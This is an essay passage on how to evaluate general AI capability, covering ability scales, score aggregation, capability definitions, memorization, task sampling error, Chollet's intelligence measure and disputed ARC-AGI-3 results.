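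Suppose a word problem needs level 2 in comprehension and level 4 in quantitative reasoning. A model that handles level 5 in comprehension but only level 3 in reasoning will probably fail it. The model's profile shows that the reasoning is too hard for it, which a score of 70% on the whole benchmark would not show. Rating the questions can also show that a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name mostly tests knowledge.

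Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict success on individual questions, and did so better than methods that learned directly from the questions' text, especially on unfamiliar tasks. This matters for the dispute over theory because the ratings would not have helped if the scales had divided tasks up in a way that had nothing to do with what makes them hard. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll score has not had to pass such a test.

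The method still relies on assumptions, since people chose the 18 scales and many of the scales come from research on the minds of people and animals. Some scales describe the question itself, such as how easy the answer is to guess, so the set depends less on human psychology than a list of human abilities would. None of the scales requires realism about intelligence. An evaluator can say that a model handles level 3 in quantitative reasoning and mean only that it usually succeeds on questions up to that level.

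### Should strengths make up for gaps?

A framework that ends in a single total needs a rule for combining abilities, and even a good list of abilities doesn't supply one. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on eight abilities and 0 on two, while another scores 0.7 on all ten. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 0.72 and 0.70, so the uneven system wins. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

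G = (x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀)^(1/10)

The even system still gets 0.70, but the uneven one gets 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero on long-term memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They call the total a convenience that could mislead, and recommend reporting the profile with it. They also compare a mind to an engine, and say that its weakest components ultimately constrain it. If that is right, adding up the parts is the wrong formula, because it lets high scores on some abilities make up for the absence of another.

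With a geometric mean, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0 because both have a zero for storage, and the score would not show two years of progress in mathematics and reasoning. The result also depends heavily on tiny differences near zero. If GPT-5 got 1% of the marks for storage by using a simple notebook, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.39, and at 10% it would be 0.49. An evaluator would therefore have to measure the model's worst ability very precisely, but tests are often least precise for the weakest abilities.

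The two formulas suit different kinds of work. Suppose each score is the chance that an ability is good enough for a job. If each job needs only one of the ten abilities, and every ability is needed equally often, a system's success rate is the arithmetic mean of its scores, so the uneven system completes 72% of the jobs and the even one 70%. If each job needs all ten abilities, and each ability succeeds or fails independently, the success rate is the product of the scores, which ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean. The even system then completes about 3% of the jobs (0.7¹⁰), and the uneven one completes none.

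Most real work lies between these extremes. A model probably needs long-term memory for a project lasting several months, but can often do without it when answering unconnected questions. Whether strengths can offset gaps therefore depends on how jobs combine abilities, which an evaluator can investigate by testing models on whole jobs as well as on separate abilities. If models with a gap in one ability fail most of the whole jobs, she has good reason not to let their other scores make up for it.

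## Does past success show how a system will do on new tasks?

A model's record on whole jobs shows which of those jobs it completed, but a firm choosing a model wants to know how it would do next month, on jobs that nobody has written yet. That is a question about capability, which the record can understate or overstate. A model may fail a test of something it can do, or pass one without having the ability being tested.

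### What it means to be able to do something

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may just have been lucky. If he gets one wrong, the light may have been poor. Even if he gets a hundred right, he may have seen those vases before and remembered their labels, or he may be judging by wear in a collection where the worn vases happen to be the forgeries.

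Under their definition, which deals with all of these cases, a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds at the task when it "tries". The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each word of the answer from the model's output. "Trying" here doesn't require a mind. A model tries to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its answer, and a tester can check this by changing the question. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the question asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If a user had told the model to reply 57 to everything, it would get the original question right but still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24.

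The tester then discards the answers on which the model wasn't trying and calculates its success rate on the rest. Suppose a model is given 1,000 addition problems, tries on only 100, and gets 98 of those right. Its success rate when it tries is 98%, but a user working under the same conditions would get a correct answer 9.8% of the time. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as the tester discards more answers. Their definition also requires success under only one set of conditions, which suits an official worried about what a skilled criminal could get out of a model. For a buyer, they suggest a narrower version that holds fixed everything the buyer's staff won't be able to change.

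None of this requires a theory of intelligence. The tester has to decide whether adding or repeating a number explains a model's answers, but she doesn't have to say what makes the model good at adding. Harding and Sharadin concede that no test of behaviour can separate two explanations that predict the same answers under all conditions, and that researchers may then have to look inside the model. An evaluator who only wants to know how often a model will succeed doesn't have to choose between such explanations, because both predict the same results.

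### Failures that hide a capability

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a creature knows (its competence) from what it does (its performance). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) shows why the distinction matters with an example from psychology. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

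The other example is a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to talk, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn grammar.

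Machines face obstacles of their own. An image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can describe a picture in any words. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 appeared to have become worse at a coding task after an update because it laid out its code differently and the marking rule couldn't process the new format. They also cite a study in which language models did significantly better on ARC puzzles when researchers changed how the software split the input into tokens, the small units of text that the models process.

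*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models too. But a model's defender can use this distinction to excuse almost any failure, since another prompt might always have worked. Nim's case suggests a reasonable limit. The defender should name the obstacle, remove it and test again, and if the model still fails, the failure should count against it.

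Removing an obstacle can also be hard to tell apart from teaching. Harding and Sharadin treat a prompt with a few worked examples as a way to bring out a capability the model already has. That may often be right, but if a tester shows Kevin ten labelled vases before his test, he might learn how to spot a forgery. To find out, she could give him examples with the wrong labels. If he did just as well, the examples would only have shown him what kind of answer she wanted.

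In *Just aware enough*, a proposal for assessing how artificial systems take in and use information, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue that ignoring competence is risky even if an evaluator cares only about a specialized system's current task, because many such systems work in places that change. A system's abilities matter to whoever oversees it because they indicate what it will do when something goes wrong. Meertens and her co-authors recommend testing each ability with several tasks and checking how consistent the system is, how well it copes with disturbances, and whether it can handle new conditions. An evaluator can record all three as observed successes and failures.

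### Answers from memory

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of tests they later take. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4 had largely memorized a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set is poor evidence that it can work out causes.

Memorized answers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has memorized the answers to half the questions in a benchmark and can solve 40% of questions it hasn't seen. It scores 70%, because it gets the memorized half right and 40% of the other half. A second model has memorized nothing and can solve 60% of unseen questions, so it scores 60%. A firm that relied on the benchmark would choose the first model and get correct answers to 40% of its own questions instead of 60%.

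A system can also get answers right for the wrong reason without having seen them before. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that it relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting a conclusion if it used mostly the same words as the premise. Under that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies that the lawyer thanked the judge. BERT did worse on examples the researchers wrote so that these rules would give wrong answers.

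In both cases, the remedy is to test the system on new questions that it can answer correctly with the skill but not with the suspected shortcut. But Harding and Sharadin accept that nobody knows how much questions must be reworded to be sure that a model isn't answering from memory.

Memory is also enough for some jobs. Some customer service programs offer users a fixed menu of, say, 200 questions, and a model that has memorized good answers to all of them can do the whole job. If an evaluator's task distribution consists of those 200 questions, she has no reason to mark the model down for memorizing. Memorization misleads her only when she uses the result to predict success on questions the model hasn't memorized, so she has to specify which questions she is testing for before she can call a memorized answer cheating.

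### How far a sample of tasks reaches

Even with fresh questions and a model that isn't relying on shortcuts, an evaluator can try only some of the tasks she cares about. Suppose she draws n tasks at random from a task distribution and tests a model on m items from each. She wants to know μ, the model's average success over the whole distribution. Task j may be easier or harder than average for this model, so its true success rate there is μ + uⱼ. Her result for the task also contains an error, eⱼ, because she used only m items. The average of her n results is

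μ + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

Let τ² be the variance of u from task to task, and σ² the variance of single items within a task. Averaging m independent items divides their variance by m, so each e has a variance of σ²/m. Averaging over n independent tasks divides both variances by n, which gives

SE² = τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

SE is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between her result and μ.

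Suppose τ is 0.3 and she tests ten tasks with 1,000 items each. She can use 0.5 for σ, the upper limit for items scored only as pass or fail. The term for differences between tasks is 0.09/10 = 0.009, and the term for differences within tasks is 0.25/10,000 = 0.000025. The standard error is about 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. If only the second term counted, the standard error would be 0.005.

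More items on the same ten tasks would hardly help, because the standard error would still be 0.095 with 100,000 items per task. If she spread her original 10,000 items over 1,000 tasks, ten per task, it would fall to 0.011. The number of tasks therefore matters far more than the number of items for someone who wants to know about untested tasks.

Dhar and colleagues support their case for generality with two theorems, but both leave out the more important error term. In proving the first, they derive a limit on the error that has two terms. One shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of items per task. The other accounts for untested tasks and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. When they compare this limit with testing on a single task, they replace both terms with one that shrinks as 1/√(nm). This drops the term for untested tasks, although their appendix still includes it.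 They make the same claim about average accuracy in the second theorem.

The claim can't be right, because the formula gives an error of zero with one task and an unlimited number of items. That would mean an engineer could learn a robot's average performance at handball, badminton and polo by testing it for long enough at handball alone.

Dhar and colleagues' second theorem is partly right. Averaging over n tasks reduces the error by a factor of about √n compared with testing one task, under the correct formula as well as theirs. In the example, one task would give a standard error of 0.30 and ten would give 0.095. But their formula makes the remaining uncertainty look about nineteen times smaller than it is.

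Even the corrected formula assumes that the evaluator draws her tasks at random from a defined population. Bean and colleagues found that benchmark makers rarely do this. Suppose 30% of the variance between tasks comes from differences between fields, and the evaluator takes all ten tasks from one field. The variance from the choice of field is then 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027, and the standard error rises to 0.18. Averaging over more tasks from the same field doesn't reduce the 0.027, so the standard error stays above 0.16 however many she adds.

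That calculation still treats the field as a random choice. If the evaluator picked it because models do well there, her result will also be too high on average, and no standard error accounts for that. Zhu successfully predicted one existing benchmark from others, but this doesn't settle whether past success carries over to new kinds of work, since the withheld benchmarks come from much the same kinds of work as the rest. A firm can't sample next year's tasks, so it can only assume that they will resemble this year's.

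### Skill that money can buy

François Chollet, who created ARC, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of skill can't isolate how well a system learns, even if the evaluator samples tasks perfectly. Developers can reach any level of skill at a task, he says, by building knowledge of it into the system or by training on unlimited data. The score therefore reflects that knowledge and data as well as the system's ability to learn, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

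People easily make the mistake of inferring a machine's general ability from its skill at one task, because the same inference is usually right about other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things too. A chess program may have got its skill from programmers who wrote the rules and strategies into it. Chollet says that in such a case the intelligence was in the programmers' work, and that people confuse this work with the program it produced. On his view, a task can demonstrate intelligence by itself only if it consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

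He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking account of what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to go beyond that experience. In a simplified form that leaves out the averaging over possible courses of training, his formula is

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ v(T) · G(T) / (P(T) + E(T)) ]

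Here v(T) is the value someone places on reaching a given level of skill at T. G(T) is the generalization difficulty, the share of a solution to T that the system couldn't take directly from its training. P(T) is how much of a solution the system had at the start, and E(T) is how much relevant information it received in training. Chollet defines G, P and E with Kolmogorov complexity and measures them relative to the length of the solution.

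Suppose two systems reach the required skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first began with 0.1 of the solution and received another 0.2 from training, so its ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second began with 0.3 and received 0.7, so its ratio is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. They would tie on a skill test, but by Chollet's measure the first learned more than three times as efficiently. He would expect it to do better than the second at learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples.

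This is a strong objection to treating a skill score as a measure of learning, but a weaker one to measuring general capability. Chollet says a skill score is appropriate when people only want the task done as specified. His own measure also requires many of the same decisions. Someone has to choose the scope and the values v(T), which are task weights. The amounts of information depend on a choice of reference machine, and no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so evaluators can't apply the formula directly.

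### What the ARC scores measure

ARC is Chollet's practical substitute for the formula. He tried to keep test-takers' prior knowledge and experience small and roughly equal instead of calculating them. He designed the puzzles to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and some stay secret so that developers can't train on them. If all test-takers start with the same knowledge and experience, a higher score should indicate more efficient learning.

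Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on millions of similar puzzles they make themselves. The model would then have far more relevant experience than a person seeing this kind of puzzle for the first time, and the score wouldn't show that difference.

The first edition is now too easy to show differences between the best models. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it in July 2026. The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small interactive worlds. The system gets no instructions and has to find out what it can do and what the goal is by trying actions. Its score depends partly on how many actions it uses compared with people. The foundation reports that people can solve all of these worlds. The best model at the time of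 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes a task to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and decides how much of the earlier exchange the model can still see. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation uses it for comparisons. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model can still see. OpenAI announced that Astra saturates the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

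Both results came out on the same day, so progress over time can't explain the difference of 37 percentage points. A supporter of OpenAI's figure could compare the standard harness to a baby's clumsy hands. On this view, Astra could always learn these worlds but kept losing track of what it had seen until better software fixed the problem. A critic could say that keeping track of what one has seen is part of learning an unfamiliar world, so OpenAI's engineers supplied some of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

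Harding and Sharadin propose treating surrounding software as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in every evaluation. Astra's harness changed between the two runs, so it counts as a condition of the test, and Astra has the capability if it succeeds with either harness. But they add that very complex surrounding software can amount to a new model. Their convention helps testers decide what to report, though testers can't use it to separate the engineers' contribution from the model's.

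Both figures are useful in practice. Someone comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5 as learners should prefer 62.7%, because a tailored harness might have helped Claude too. A firm that will use Astra with OpenAI's software has more reason to look at 99.9%, provided that its own work resembles the test. As with Barack and Jaegle's battery and bulb, that result comes from the model and the software together. Testing older and weaker models with similar features could narrow the dispute further. If their scores rose nearly as much, the software would account for most of the gain.

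Neither figure shows whether Astra learns efficiently in Chollet's sense. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months could mean newer models need less experience to master an unfamiliar world. It could also mean their developers gave them much more practice with such interactive worlds. In Chollet's formula, the first explanation lowers E(T) and the second raises it, but the ARC score is the same in both cases.

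### The case for speed

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop the comparison with people. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. People are good at what their ancestors needed for survival, and they seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

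They propose that researchers aim instead for a system that can adapt to outperform people at anything people do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Their main reason is practical, since a system might have endlessly many skills and an evaluator who tests them one by one will never finish. They also expect specialists to outperform generalists with the same resources, as AlphaFold did by concentrating on predicting protein shapes. A system that learns quickly could specialize in whatever its user needs.

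Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that the human brain is extremely general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time and memory, people can learn to do only a tiny share of what is possible. Both claims could be true, since Hassabis is describing what a learner could eventually do, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do within a lifetime. The second matters more to people who use AI because they need results within a limited time.

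Learning speed is hard to measure because learning uses several resources, including data and computing time. Suppose one system masters a task after 50 examples and ten hours of computing, while another takes 500 examples and one hour. The second finishes ten times faster but needs ten times as much data. A hospital with 60 records of a rare disease could use only the first system, while a company with plentiful data and a deadline a few hours away could use only the second.

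What a system knows before the test is a bigger problem. A system that already knows a task needs no time to learn it, so it would get the best possible score for learning speed. Developers could therefore raise a system's speed score the same way they raise its skill score, by training it on the test tasks beforehand. Chollet's formula is meant to correct for this by dividing by prior knowledge and experience, but a measure of speed alone includes no such correction.

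An evaluator also has to measure learning speed on particular tasks, and a system may learn programming languages quickly and dance steps slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to useful tasks, but they leave open what makes a task useful and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. It does affect the measurement, since a different list of useful tasks could put a different system first. They criticize OpenAI's definition of AGI because evaluators would have to test systems on an ever-growing set of tasks. Measuring speed over all useful tasks has the same problem, and in both cases evaluators can test a sample instead.

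### Learning as a task

A neutral evaluator can accept much of what Chollet and the advocates of speed say without adopting their definitions, because she can make learning one of her tasks. She might give a model the rules of an invented card game, allow it 20 practice games, and count how many of the next 100 it wins. The task description includes the teaching material and the limits on time and computing. She can average the observed success rate with her other results without taking a view on what intelligence is. ARC-AGI-3 is already a test of this kind.

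She can also vary the amount of practice to get a learning curve. Suppose model X wins 20% of games with no practice and 80% after 20 practice games, while model Y wins 70% with no practice and also reaches 80%. Someone with time for the practice games can choose either, but someone who needs a good player immediately should choose Y. X improved by 60 points and Y by 10, so someone who expects to face many games for which neither model has relevant knowledge may prefer X.

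That last preference depends on how the evaluator treats prior knowledge. If she scores the models by improvement, Y loses because it started well, and the makers of X could lower its score by teaching it something useful about card games before the test. If she scores them by the final result, she ignores how much each model already knew, which Chollet warned against.

An evaluator could try to avoid the problem by using only new tasks, but no task is new in every respect. A model that knows bridge has an advantage in an invented game with trumps and tricks, and a model that has read a lot of Turkish has an advantage in an invented language with a similar grammar. So an evaluator who calls a task new has decided which similarities to ignore.

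For many purposes she can make that decision without a theory of intelligence. A software firm that adopts new tools every month wants a model that can use them quickly, whether through fast learning or wide knowledge of older tools. The firm's evaluator can test models on tools that came out after their training ended, with the manuals that staff would have. She doesn't need to discount success that comes from wide knowledge, because that knowledge will probably help with next month's tools too.

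An evaluator who wants to compare learning ability itself, with the effects of knowledge removed, has to say which parts of a system are knowledge and which are the ability to learn. A model may have learned from millions of earlier problems to check its guesses. That habit comes from experience, but it also makes the model better at learning from then on. The model's measured efficiency will be lower if the habit counts as experience than if it counts as ability. Chollet draws the line at what he considers innate in people, because he wants to compare machines with human intelligence. That is sensible for his purpose, but it relies on a theory of the human mind, so an evaluator who did the same could no longer claim to be neutral about what intelligence is.

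The software firm can check whether its learning tests are worth running. In January, its evaluator could give several models both an ordinary skill test and a learning test, use each test to forecast how well the models will do on the tools that appear by June, and write the forecasts down. If the forecasts from the learning test are more accurate, the firm should rely on that test more when it chooses its next model. If both sets of forecasts are poor, the new tools probably differ from the old ones in a way that her tasks didn't cover, and she will need different tasks.
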